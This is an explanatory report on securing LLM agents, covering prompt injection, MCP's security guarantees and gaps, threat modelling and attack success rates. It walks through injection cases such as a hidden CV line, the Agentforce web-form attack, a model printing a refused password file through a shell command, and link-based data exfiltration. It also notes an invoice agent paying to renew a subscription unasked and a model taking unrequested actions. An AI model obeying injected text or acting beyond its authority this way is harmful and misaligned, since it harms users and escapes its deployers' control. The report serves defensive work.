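# Securing deployed LLM agents: what frameworks guarantee and what deployers must provide

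## How an agent acts, and what counts as a security guarantee

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools, read their results and choose its next step. Besides producing text for a person to read, as a chatbot does, an agent can edit files, run commands, send mail and approve payments. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, write and run code on a developer's machine. The software that runs the loop is the *harness*. It assembles the model's input, called the prompt or the context, and carries out the model's tool calls. A *framework* is a reusable library or product for building harnesses, and the *deployer* is the person or organisation that configures an agent, gives it access and puts it to use.

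A programmer decides in advance what an ordinary program may do with its inputs. An agent's model instead chooses its actions based on text, some of which strangers write, and this creates a security problem that ordinary programs mostly don't have. Anyone who relies on an agent therefore needs to know which limits on it hold whatever the model writes, and which hold only while the model behaves as intended. The answer depends on where in the agent's loop text turns into action.

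### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose an office worker asks an agent what time she is meeting a supplier on Friday, and the agent has a tool that searches her mail.

The harness starts by building a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what Codex puts in it: definitions of the available tools, standing instructions, a description of the agent's permissions, the working directory and finally the user's message. The harness sends all this to the model provider, along with a key for the deployer's account. The model then generates either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a tool's name and some arguments, here perhaps `search_mail` and the words "supplier Friday". The tool call is text, and the mailbox isn't searched until the harness acts on it.

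When the harness runs the call, it passes the arguments to the tool, which logs in to the mail service with a credential that the user or the deployer supplied earlier. The tool returns the matching messages as text. The harness appends them to the prompt and queries the model again, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of calls before that happens. Each new prompt includes the earlier history, so a sentence from the second result can still influence the two-hundredth call.

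| Step | Credential in use | Outside text that enters |
|---|---|---|
| Harness builds the prompt | None | The user's message, tool descriptions, project files |
| Model generates a reply | Key for the model provider's service | None |
| Harness runs the tool call | Token or password for the mail service | None |
| Harness appends the result | None | Mail from anyone who knows the address |

The mail password never appears in the prompt. The model writes a request, and code that holds the password carries it out. Keeping secrets from the model is worthwhile, but it does not stop the model from using the access they provide.

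### How tools connect: the Model Context Protocol

Many tools reach the harness through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and later donated to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The *host* is the application the user runs, and it contains the harness. It creates one *client* per connection, and each client talks to exactly one *server*, a program that offers tools. The host decides which connections to allow, handles the user's consent and keeps the full conversation. By design, servers should not read the whole conversation or see into one another.

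This separation ends at the model's prompt, where the host combines what all the servers return. A sentence in a calendar server's reply can therefore lead the model to call the mail server, even if both servers follow every rule.

A mail search over MCP takes two exchanges. The client sends a `tools/list` request and receives each tool's name, description and expected arguments. Later it sends `tools/call` with a tool's name and arguments and receives the result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. The specification also says that a person SHOULD always be able to refuse a call. In standards language, SHOULD is a recommendation that allows exceptions, unlike MUST.

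A client can connect to a server in two standard ways, and messages have the same meaning in both, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). The two ways differ considerably in who can connect and where the credentials are kept.

The first is a local process. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text over the server's standard input and output. The server takes its credentials from its environment, such as variables the user has set. Like any program the user starts, it normally runs with that user's rights unless someone confines it.

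The second is a service that clients reach over HTTP. The server runs independently and may serve many clients at once. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to check the Origin header, which identifies the website behind a browser's request. Without this check, a hostile web page could use a visitor's browser to communicate with a server on the visitor's own machine. Authentication is only a SHOULD, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a server can support MCP without verifying who is calling it.

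### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker puts where the model will read it and that makes the model act for the attacker. The term dates from 2022.

In *direct* injection, the attacker is the person typing to the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has write access across the file system, even though the insider has no right to touch the logs. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGATE* that this kind of attack requires the user and the operator to be different people. A developer who runs an agent on her own laptop with her own access gains nothing by attacking it.

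In *indirect* injection, the attacker needs no access to the agent and only has to write something and wait for the agent to process it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve it. In the mail example, anyone who knows the worker's address can email her, and the text enters the prompt when she asks her innocent question about Friday.

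Engineers have solved similar problems in older systems. The American telephone network used to carry its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so people could whistle commands to a switch. AT&T ended this with Signaling System 7, which moved the commands to a separate channel (Schneier 2024, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*). The same flaw in databases allowed SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which prevent the database engine from interpreting a user's input as a command.

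A language model has no such second channel. It receives one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role, such as developer or user, but Bolin describes a role as indicating how much weight the content should have. A model that has learned to give a stranger's email very little weight can still occasionally give it too much. David C reviews the current remedies, which are detecting attacks, training models to put real instructions first, and marking data as data. In his view, they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

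Even a perfect reader would have trouble deciding which text to obey, because people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in a document. Zhang and Cheng's group describe a runbook, a list of maintenance steps, in which one step copies a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, part of the internet's public address book. The value is a secret key to the server, so this step would make the key public. But reading a file and updating a record are both routine, and following the runbook is the agent's job.

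### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* introduced the term with a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it permission to write files there so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, and one day a user supplied the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

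Hardy finds no faulty line of code. He concludes that the compiler failed because it ran with authority from two sources, its own and its user's, and had no way to specify which one to use. His remedy is the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file then has no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

An agent with access to a mailbox is in the same position as the compiler, except that its requests may come from any sentence in the prompt. This is why David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could fix the compiler by letting it state whose authority it was using. A model given the same choice may choose wrongly, because the attacker's text is part of the input it uses to choose. Capabilities still help, but only by limiting which authorities the model can choose from.

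### The untrusted-model test

If nobody can rule out that the model will obey an attacker, it is prudent to assume that it will. The untrusted-model test examines what can still happen if the attacker writes the model's entire output, including every tool name, every argument and every sentence to the user. The attacker can change the harness, the tools and the deployer's settings only through that output. A security property that still holds under these conditions is a *guarantee*, given the stated assumptions, while one that depends on what the model writes is a *tendency*. David C reasons in the same way when he equates the impact of prompt injection with the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

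The mail agent might have a rule against writing to anyone outside the company. If the rule is only a line in the prompt, the agent will tend to follow it but might not, even if the provider has trained the model to respect such lines. The rule is a guarantee if the mail service refuses outside recipients for the agent's account and the agent has no other way to send data out, such as a web browser.

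Confirmation prompts provide only a partial guarantee. A harness can guarantee that no message leaves before someone clicks "allow", but the protection also depends on that person considering the request, and Anthropic observes that users sometimes tune out repeated requests. The harness also has to receive the click as an event from its own interface. As Zhang and colleagues stress, the model's written claim that the user has agreed does not justify any action.

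Some attacks don't go through a tool. The candidate with the doctored CV wants a high score, which the model writes directly in its output. Under the test, he can choose that score himself, so the only protection is to limit what the score is used to decide.

A tendency is still useful, because a model that resists 99% of attempts makes successful attacks rarer and gives defenders time. An attacker who has to refine a method leaves failed calls in the logs. But over a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections, monitors traffic for attacks and pays outsiders to break its systems, but it says that even together these safeguards "are not a guarantee".

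### Enforcement points and least privilege

A guarantee needs an *enforcement point*, which is code outside the model that every relevant action must pass through and that can block the action. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set three requirements for such code: nobody must be able to bypass it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

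Agents make all three of Anderson's conditions harder to meet. *AGATE* calls the harness the natural enforcement point because the model's tool calls pass through it, but a check there covers only the call itself. If the call starts a script, the harness may miss what the script does, and a check on the mail tool achieves little when the agent can also run shell commands that reach the same mail account. Tampering is a risk wherever an agent can edit files, since the harness's own settings may be among them. Size is a problem too, because a complete harness is a large program, and a second language model that judges the first is far too large to test completely and may read the same hostile text. AGATE, an experimental gate for tool calls, uses no models in its decisions, but one attack still got past its rules by rewriting a parameter, and six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios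 ran into refusals. Anderson's conditions ensure that a rule applies every time, but not that it is the right rule.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives two further principles. *Complete mediation* means checking permissions on every access. An agent that checks them once at start-up and then relies on the stored answer violates this principle. *Least privilege* means giving every program and user only the rights the job requires. A calendar bot that serves one person but can read everyone's meetings has too many rights. An enforcement point stops only what the rules forbid, so least privilege limits harm by making the rules allow less. An agent's *blast radius* is the harm it can still do after all enforced controls have applied.

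David C relays a version of least privilege for agents, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the tools its owner would let a stranger use. This is hard to apply because people use agents for open-ended work, and few can list the necessary rights before the work begins. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed, hand-written policies soon become outdated, and propose a component that learns how much data each task needs. However, they store what it learns as prompts for a model, so under the untrusted-model test it counts as a tendency rather than a guarantee. The part of their design that could count as a guarantee is a separate firewall with fixed rules.

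### Four parties

Four parties share responsibility for security, though one company may fill several of these roles. The *model provider* trains and runs the model. Training can make injection fail more often, but it cannot produce a guarantee, because the test assumes that the attacker controls the model's output. The *framework author* writes the code that turns a tool call into an action, and can build an enforcement point there. The *tool or server operator* controls the last check before the action is carried out. MCP requires server operators to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, but a specification cannot enforce these requirements. The *deployer* chooses the tools, the credentials and the machine, which determine how much damage a successful attack can do.

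Security gaps arise where one party leaves enforcement to another. Codex, for example, sandboxes its shell tool, limiting what shell commands can access, but leaves MCP tools to enforce their own guardrails. A deployer who connects an MCP server to Codex relies on whoever runs that server for those guardrails, and has to find out what the server checks.

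## Describing a deployment and the attackers it faces

How much harm a missing check can do depends on where the agent is deployed. A payment tool that accepts any request is harmless on a laptop with simulated payments, but it can do serious harm when the payments are real and the agent reads an inbox that strangers can write to. Before looking for missing checks, a deployer therefore writes a *threat model*, which describes who might attack the agent, what they could reach through it and how bad the result could be.

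An online shop might run an agent that reads customers' email, looks up their orders and issues refunds. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent finds the order, returns the money and replies with an apology. To do this, it needs access to the shop's mailbox and order database, and a key to its payment service.

### Six questions

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, recommends tracing the path from untrusted text to a harmful action and then finding the independent boundary that limits the damage. Six questions bring out most of that path:

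1. Who can put text into the agent's context?
2. Whose authority does the agent use?
3. What can it read and change?
4. Where can it send data?
5. Who shares it?
6. Which effects can nobody undo?

Anyone who knows the shop's email address can put text into the refund agent's context. People who never email the shop can too, because an order may include a delivery note that the buyer typed at checkout or a courier's tracking message. The programmer Simon Willison recounts a 2025 demonstration against Salesforce's Agentforce in which the attack arrived through a public form for sales enquiries and took effect only when an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, an attack from one session can also reappear in a later one. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, calls a poisoned memory entry a backdoor that loads every session. He ranks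 injections by how far they spread: within one session, through the agent's memory, through messages to another agent, or through a store that many agents read.

It is easy to mistake a working credential for authority to act. The shop's payment key works for every order, so the agent can refund a stranger's purchase as easily as one made by the customer writing to it. In an OpenAI example that involves no attacker, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount are within the rules, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

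When listing what an agent can read and change, the deployer has to consider all its tools together. By default, Google's coding tool Antigravity refused to open files that a project's version-control system was set to ignore, including a file of cloud passwords. Willison describes an attack by the security firm PromptArmor in which the model, after this refusal, printed the password file with a shell command. A deployer who had listed only the file tool's rights would have recorded that file as inaccessible.

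An agent can leak data without appearing to send it, by putting stolen text in a web address it visits, a search query or the address of an image that the user's screen loads. Anthropic once limited Claude's page-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site whose pages linked to one another letter by letter and asked Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. Willison reports that this worked, and that Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. The refund agent could leak data in its replies or, less obviously, in the reference line on a refund if it can write one.

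Sharing an agent can create security risks even when everyone involved is honest. If one session handles two customers' emails, the first customer's address is still in the context when the model answers the second. Staff with different rights to the same orders may also share the agent.

A shop can restore a deleted order from a backup and perhaps recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's home address. OpenAI likewise notes that reading sensitive data may be impossible to reverse, even though it changes nothing in a system.

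The answers go out of date. An update may give a read-only connector a write action, so OpenAI recommends another review whenever an agent gets new tools, new data, more autonomy or a new place to run. For a large system, it suggests modelling the parts separately before combining them, starting with the keys and tokens, the machine the agent runs on, the gateways that check its requests, and the tools.

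### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI's guide turns these answers into three measures. The *reachable surface* is everything within the agent's reach: what it can read, which systems it can use, what it can do in them and where it can send information. The *effective blast radius*, or simply the blast radius, is the harm that enforced controls still allow. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before a person or another system has to make an independent decision.

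Suppose the shop's payment service rejects any single refund above $100 and returns money only to the card that paid. The agent's reachable surface includes every order and every customer's card. The card rule keeps a thief from sending the money to himself, although a dishonest customer can still get a refund and keep the lamp. The $100 limit doesn't cap the total, so an agent that issues 300 refunds overnight can lose the shop $30,000 without exceeding it. If the service also stops refunds at $1,000 a day until a manager approves more, the maximum completed effect, measured in money, falls to $1,000 a day.

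OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply. Approval limits what goes out in the replies, but the agent still reads sensitive records and could leak them through any other open channel. The blast radius therefore still includes a leak of customer data.

The reliability of an approval also depends on whether a person or a classifier gives it. Willison describes an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid developers in which one permission request per session was, without their knowledge, for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Auto mode, a Claude Code setting that has a classifier judge tool calls, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. A deployer who counts human approval as an independent decision should probably assume that the human will usually approve. The classifier is better, but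 it is a model and may still err, and OpenAI holds that advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

### Two shortcuts and their gaps

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a faster test for one kind of harm, the theft of data. An agent is open to it when it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
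- a way to communicate with the outside

An attacker needs all three: a way to reach the model, something to steal and a way to get it out. The refund agent has all three, and so did GitHub's MCP server, which by itself could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code and publish changes where an attacker could see them. Willison advises people who mix tools from different makers to avoid combining all three. He distrusts products that promise to detect 95% of attacks, because attackers will look for the 5% that get through.

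The test covers only data theft. If the shop removed the reply tool and blocked every other way to send data out, no private data would leak, but an email could still make the agent cancel all open orders.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case by widening the third condition. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta's rule allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

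- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

The refund agent needs all three to do its job, so following the rule limits what it can do. Without A, it could read mail only from senders the shop already trusts, which excludes most customers. Without B, it couldn't look up real orders. Without C, it could still read the mail and the orders, but a person would have to confirm each refund and reply. This last design is sensible, but the shop has to pay that person, and the study of developers gives little reason to think they will catch much.

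Meta's diagram, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes, labels each overlap of two properties "Safe". That label is too generous, since Meta itself says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes, excessive privileges, spam or false statements in an agent's answers. Meta also warns that users may confirm actions blindly. One of its examples is a coding agent with access to production systems and only trusted inputs, so it has properties B and C. Strangers cannot inject anything into this agent, but it can still delete the wrong database. OpenAI found that, in rare cases, GPT-5.6 took or attempted actions the user had not asked for.

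The rule counts properties within a session, so memory that carries over between sessions makes it harder to apply. An agent might read a hostile web page on Monday, when it has no access to private data, and save a note. On Tuesday it reads only trusted mail, has access to the order database and loads the note. The note is untrusted input, so Tuesday's session has three properties, although each session seems to have only two.

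### Five deployments

Attackers vary more between deployments than the software does. Five typical cases cover most of the range, and two of them involve terms that need defining. An *MCP gateway* is a proxy between agents and many MCP servers that authenticates, filters, routes and logs calls. A *swarm* is a group of agents that pass tasks, messages or authority to one another, and its *tenants* are customers whose data and actions must stay separate.

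| Deployment | Attackers | Assets | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local agent without secrets | Authors of the files, packages and web pages it reads | The developer's work and machine | Planted code that the developer later ships |
| Local agent with real credentials | The same people, and anyone whose messages it reads | Keys, source code, live systems | Stolen keys or a wiped production database |
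| Internal tool shared by staff | Employees, and outsiders whose text reaches the tool | Records and powers that differ between employees | Someone uses rights he lacks, or company records leak |
| Agents behind an MCP gateway | Hostile tool servers, hijacked agents, anyone who breaks into the gateway | Access to every connected service | One breach opens all those services |
| Internet-facing swarm with many tenants | Anyone online, including paying tenants | Every tenant's data and money | An attack on one tenant spreads to the rest |

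The refund agent could pass through all five. It begins on a developer's laptop, with invented orders and a fake payment service. A malicious instruction in a downloaded package might damage the developer's code, but no money is at risk. That is true only if the agent can't reach any secrets on the laptop, but a program running with the developer's permissions can often open her saved passwords as easily as her project folder.

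She then connects the agent to the real mailbox and the real payment key to investigate a customer's complaint about a missing refund. The program and the machine haven't changed, but every customer can now try to get at the key.

Once the agent works, the support staff start to use it. Its owner, until then the only user, had no reason to type a malicious request into it. Now a clerk who may refund up to $50 can ask the agent for a $100 refund, which the agent is allowed to issue. If the payment service receives only the agent's key, it cannot distinguish the clerk's requests from his manager's.

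As the company grows, it moves its mail, order and payment tools behind a gateway, and the marketing department connects its own agents to it. A hostile tool server that marketing added can return text to an agent that can reach the payment tools, unless the gateway separates the two departments.

Finally, the company sells the service to a thousand other shops. One agent reads mail, another looks up orders, and a third makes payments. An attacker can now become a tenant by opening an account, so he no longer has to find a shop to target. The agent that makes payments may never see his email, only another agent's summary asking for a refund.

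Real systems often fall between these cases. Agentforce looked like an internal tool, but the attack on it began in a public web form. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, serves one person and may hold that person's credentials, but it connects to messaging services through which other people can send it messages. Claude Code for the web runs a coding agent on Anthropic's machines instead of the developer's laptop, which separates the agent from the laptop's secrets but makes the developer one of many customers. OpenAI also describes hybrids, in which a provider runs the harness while the tools stay inside a company's network, and it divides the security duties accordingly.

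A deployer whose system fits more than one row should therefore take the attackers from one row and the assets from another. The Agentforce case combines the last row's attackers with the third row's assets. Calling such a tool "internal" describes its users but leaves out the people who can write to it.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

The number of attempts grows along with the audience. The earlier calculation for a hundred attempts works for any number n. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others, the chance of at least one success is

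1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, for illustration, an attacker has about a 5% chance of at least one success in five attempts, 39% in 50 and 99% in 500. A developer who reads mostly her own files might encounter five hostile texts in a year, while a public inbox could receive 500 in a bad week.

Recent tests put p on both sides of 1%. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1, including a test with 1,804 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had chosen from public competitions because they worked on many models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from any other laboratory, and in 24% to 53% against most of the others. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November in *Introducing Claude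 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Fixed attacks can make a model look more secure than it is, because real attackers change attacks that fail. Anthropic therefore also used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios it then attacked. Shade succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 with *probes*, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. A stronger version of Shade, trained for longer, reached 12.8%. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know their target so well and risk detection with each attempt. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model has 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection, meaning 2.87% of indirect attacks succeed.

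The formula turns these rates into the following chances of at least one success:

| Rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Fable 5.1, fixed attacks) | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% (illustration) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2.05% (Fable 5.1 with probes, Shade) | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, indirect attacks) | 14% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 12.8% (Fable 5.1 with probes, stronger Shade) | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

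The formula depends on attempts being independent, but Anthropic's figures contradict that assumption. At 2.05% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would break a scenario with 98% probability, or about 39 of the 40, whereas Shade broke 18. The formula also overestimates the success rate against an earlier model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred, where the formula predicts 99%.

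The likely reason is that an average hides large differences between scenarios. If attacks succeed 4% of the time in one scenario and never in another, the average is 2%, and the formula predicts that 200 attempts will almost certainly break either one. But no number of attempts will break the second. This shouldn't reassure a deployer much, because she doesn't know in advance which kind of scenario she has built, and if it is the first kind, the average understates her risk.

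Attempts can fail to be independent in other ways. Sending the same email to a thousand identical agents is closer to making one attempt with a thousand victims than to making a thousand attempts. The model may also change between attempts. In the first Shade test, Anthropic's cyber-misuse classifier diverted so many requests from Fable 5.1 to the older Claude Opus 4.8 that Opus 4.8 answered 95% of those that received a valid response. All the successes without probes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

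A newer model isn't necessarily better against every kind of attacker. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every reported injection test, but it refused malicious requests from its own users least often of the models compared. The first result helps a shop whose attackers send email, but the second matters more to a shop worried about misuse by its clerks.

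Some recent tests have found no successful attacks. In one, auto mode, which adds its classifier to the probes, stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. That is a strong result, but zero out of 110 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 2.7% of such scenarios being breakable. The attacks also came from tests on an older model, so nobody had refined them against Fable 5.1.

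In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison would like to believe the problem is solved for Claude Code, but he doubts any version of auto mode could stop one attack he has in mind. In that attack, the agent follows a package's instructions to fetch some model files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals whatever data it can find. The command looks like ordinary setup, and the theft happens inside the program once it is running.

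## Reading what a framework or protocol promises

Once a deployer has described her agent's attackers, she needs to know which of their attacks the software already stops. Three sources can help her find out. A *specification* defines what software must do to conform to a standard. The *default configuration* determines what a program does until someone changes its settings. In a *security policy*, the maintainers tell researchers which faults they will accept as vulnerabilities, and therefore which behaviour they do not intend to change.

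Specifications and policies mix promises with advice, often in the same paragraph. A hurried reader can easily mistake "clients should request only the permissions they need" for a description of what clients do.

### Four classes of promise

It helps to sort each security property into one of four classes:

- *Enforced by default*: in a fresh installation, code refuses the forbidden action.
- *Available if switched on*: the code exists, but someone has to install, enable or configure it.
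- *Recommended only*: a document advises it, and nothing checks whether anyone took the advice.
- *Disclaimed*: the maintainers leave it to someone else. A property that no document mentions belongs here too, because nobody has promised it.

Only the first two classes can provide a guarantee, and only if the check runs outside the model. A rule in a framework's default prompt makes the model more likely to comply but doesn't guarantee that it will.

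The capitalised words in a specification help with the sorting. A SHOULD goes into the third class. A MUST is harder to place because a specification cannot enforce its own requirements. Whoever writes a client or a server has to build the check, and the property holds only in programs where they have done so. A MUST may also apply to software the deployer does not control. If the refund agent's shop runs the client and a stranger runs the server, the shop can complain when the server violates a MUST but cannot make the stranger comply. Many MUSTs also apply only to software that supports some optional feature.

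A lower-case "must" is weaker still, because by the usual convention for internet standards, words like this have their formal meaning only in capitals. The key principles in Model Context Protocol (2025), the previous revision of MCP, are in lower case: users must explicitly consent to all data access, and hosts must obtain consent before exposing a user's data to a server. The US National Security Agency's assessment, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), quotes the 2025 documentation's admission that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The current Model Context Protocol architecture still makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent.

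### What MCP makes mandatory

The current revision of MCP dates from 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol Blog gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next one.

Suppose the shop's payment tools sit behind a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server on the internet. Authorization is optional in MCP, but if the server's operator supports it, the protocol sets rules for *access tokens*, the strings that let a program call a service. An *authorization server* issues each token for an *audience*, the one service that should accept it. The client must name the intended MCP server when it requests a token. The MCP server must reject any token meant for another service, and it must not pass the client's token on to the systems behind it. The shop can test whether the server rejects such tokens by sending it one meant for a different service. A conforming server returns a 401 error.

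These properties are in the second class, available if switched on. They all limit where a token can go, but not what the agent does with a valid one. If instructions in an email hijack the refund agent, the agent sends its refund request to the right server with the right token, and every mandatory check passes.

Some mandatory checks also depend on another party following a recommendation. A client may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them can try to make the client hand over a login code that came from an honest one. To prevent this, the honest server includes its name in its response, and the client compares that name with the one it recorded earlier. The client MUST make this comparison if the response includes a name, but the server only SHOULD include one. If the server neither includes its name nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds.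 *Security Best Practices*, a companion guide to Model Context Protocol, acknowledges that the defence offers no protection when an honest server leaves its name out, and says that a future revision is expected to change this SHOULD to a MUST.

Permissions have a similar weakness. A token carries *scopes*, which are named permissions such as reading or writing files, and clients SHOULD request only those they need. But a general-purpose client often can't tell which scopes a new server requires. If the server doesn't specify any, the client SHOULD request every scope on the server's published list. The maintainers intend that list to contain the minimum for basic use, and they describe publishing every scope as a common mistake in their guide. If an operator does publish every scope, a client that follows the recommendations can get a token for everything the server can do.

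The authorization rules do not cover local servers. If a client offers one-click installation of a local server, the guide says it MUST show the user the full command and wait for approval. Running the server in a sandbox would limit the harm from a bad decision, but this is only a SHOULD, so the mandatory protection depends on the user's judgement.

A feature's name can also suggest more protection than it provides. MCP's *Roots* feature lets a client tell a server which directories to work in. The consultancy IntuitionLabs points out that Roots are advisory and do not stop a server from opening files elsewhere. The maintainers deprecated the feature in July.

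### The NSA's criticisms and the July revision

The NSA's May 2026 assessment concluded that MCP's security was "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The assessment cites the protocol's November 2025 revision, so some of its criticisms may be out of date. Readers can check them against Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, which lists what the maintainers changed in July.

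One of the NSA's criticisms was that MCP reverses a familiar pattern by letting servers send queries to clients as well as answer them. The new revision addresses this almost completely, because a server can no longer start such an exchange. It has to wait for a call and reply that it needs more input, and the client can then repeat the call with the input added. A hostile server can still use that reply to ask for something it shouldn't have, such as a password.

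The July revision of MCP only partly addresses the criticism of sessions. The NSA warned that an attacker who took over a session could impersonate the client. The revision makes MCP stateless and removes sessions. According to the security company Akamai, this eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level, but applications now have to manage their own state, which creates new opportunities for abuse. For example, a server that needs to keep a shopping basket between calls issues an identifier and receives it back as an ordinary tool argument. Since the model writes the tool arguments, an attacker who controls its output can supply any identifier they know or can guess. The guide forbids servers from treating the identifier as proof of who is calling, but only recommends that they tie it to the user who received it.

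The NSA's claim that the core specification did not mandate any management of the token life cycle seems too broad. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) contains at least one such requirement, for refresh tokens, which a client uses to obtain new access tokens. If the client cannot keep a secret, as with a desktop application, the authorization server MUST replace the refresh token regularly. This rule isn't in the list of July changes, so it probably existed when the NSA wrote. The NSA's point does hold for access tokens, because short lifetimes are still only a SHOULD.

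Other criticisms remain open, starting with optional authorization. Another is that a user who connects to someone else's server approves it once, and its operator can later change what the tools do without a new approval. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation, then switched after its second use to a hostile one that got the agent to reveal the user's messages. Under the July revision, a client can subscribe to notices that a server's tool list has changed, but the server sends those notices, and a hostile operator can leave them out. The revision's list of changes does not include a requirement for new approval when tools change.

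The NSA also found that MCP left audit logging to implementers. The maintainers have since deprecated MCP's own logging feature and now direct developers to general tools such as OpenTelemetry. These tools may well be better, but the deployer still has to set them up. The NSA found that MCP lacked message signatures and a way to exchange users' roles, and the list of changes includes neither.

The criticisms still apply to software that follows the November revision, even those that the July revision addresses, so the NSA's advice to deployers remains useful. The NSA recommends isolating each tool at the operating-system level, sending outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy, logging the exact parameters of every call, and scanning the network for unauthorised MCP servers.

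### What a security policy rules out

A specification sets requirements for other people's software, while a security policy covers what the maintainers will repair. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the maintainers accept reports of login bypasses, leaked tokens and access across tenants, among other things, if the cause is a flaw in the specification or in the official SDKs, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers.

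This list includes access across tenants, so a researcher can report a vulnerability if an SDK mixes up two customers' data. But using the SDK isn't enough to keep customers' data separate on a server, because that also depends on code the server's developer writes.

The exclusions are more useful to a deployer. Over stdio, the transport for local servers, the SDK does not protect the client and server from each other. The maintainers reason that a malicious server can already execute code because someone has run it, and that a malicious client fully controls the process it started. Anyone who runs local servers with reduced rights has to enforce that isolation themselves, because the SDK's stdio transport "is not a sandbox". A vulnerability report about stdio is still in scope if the same faulty code is reachable over the network or if the fault allows an escape from a sandbox.

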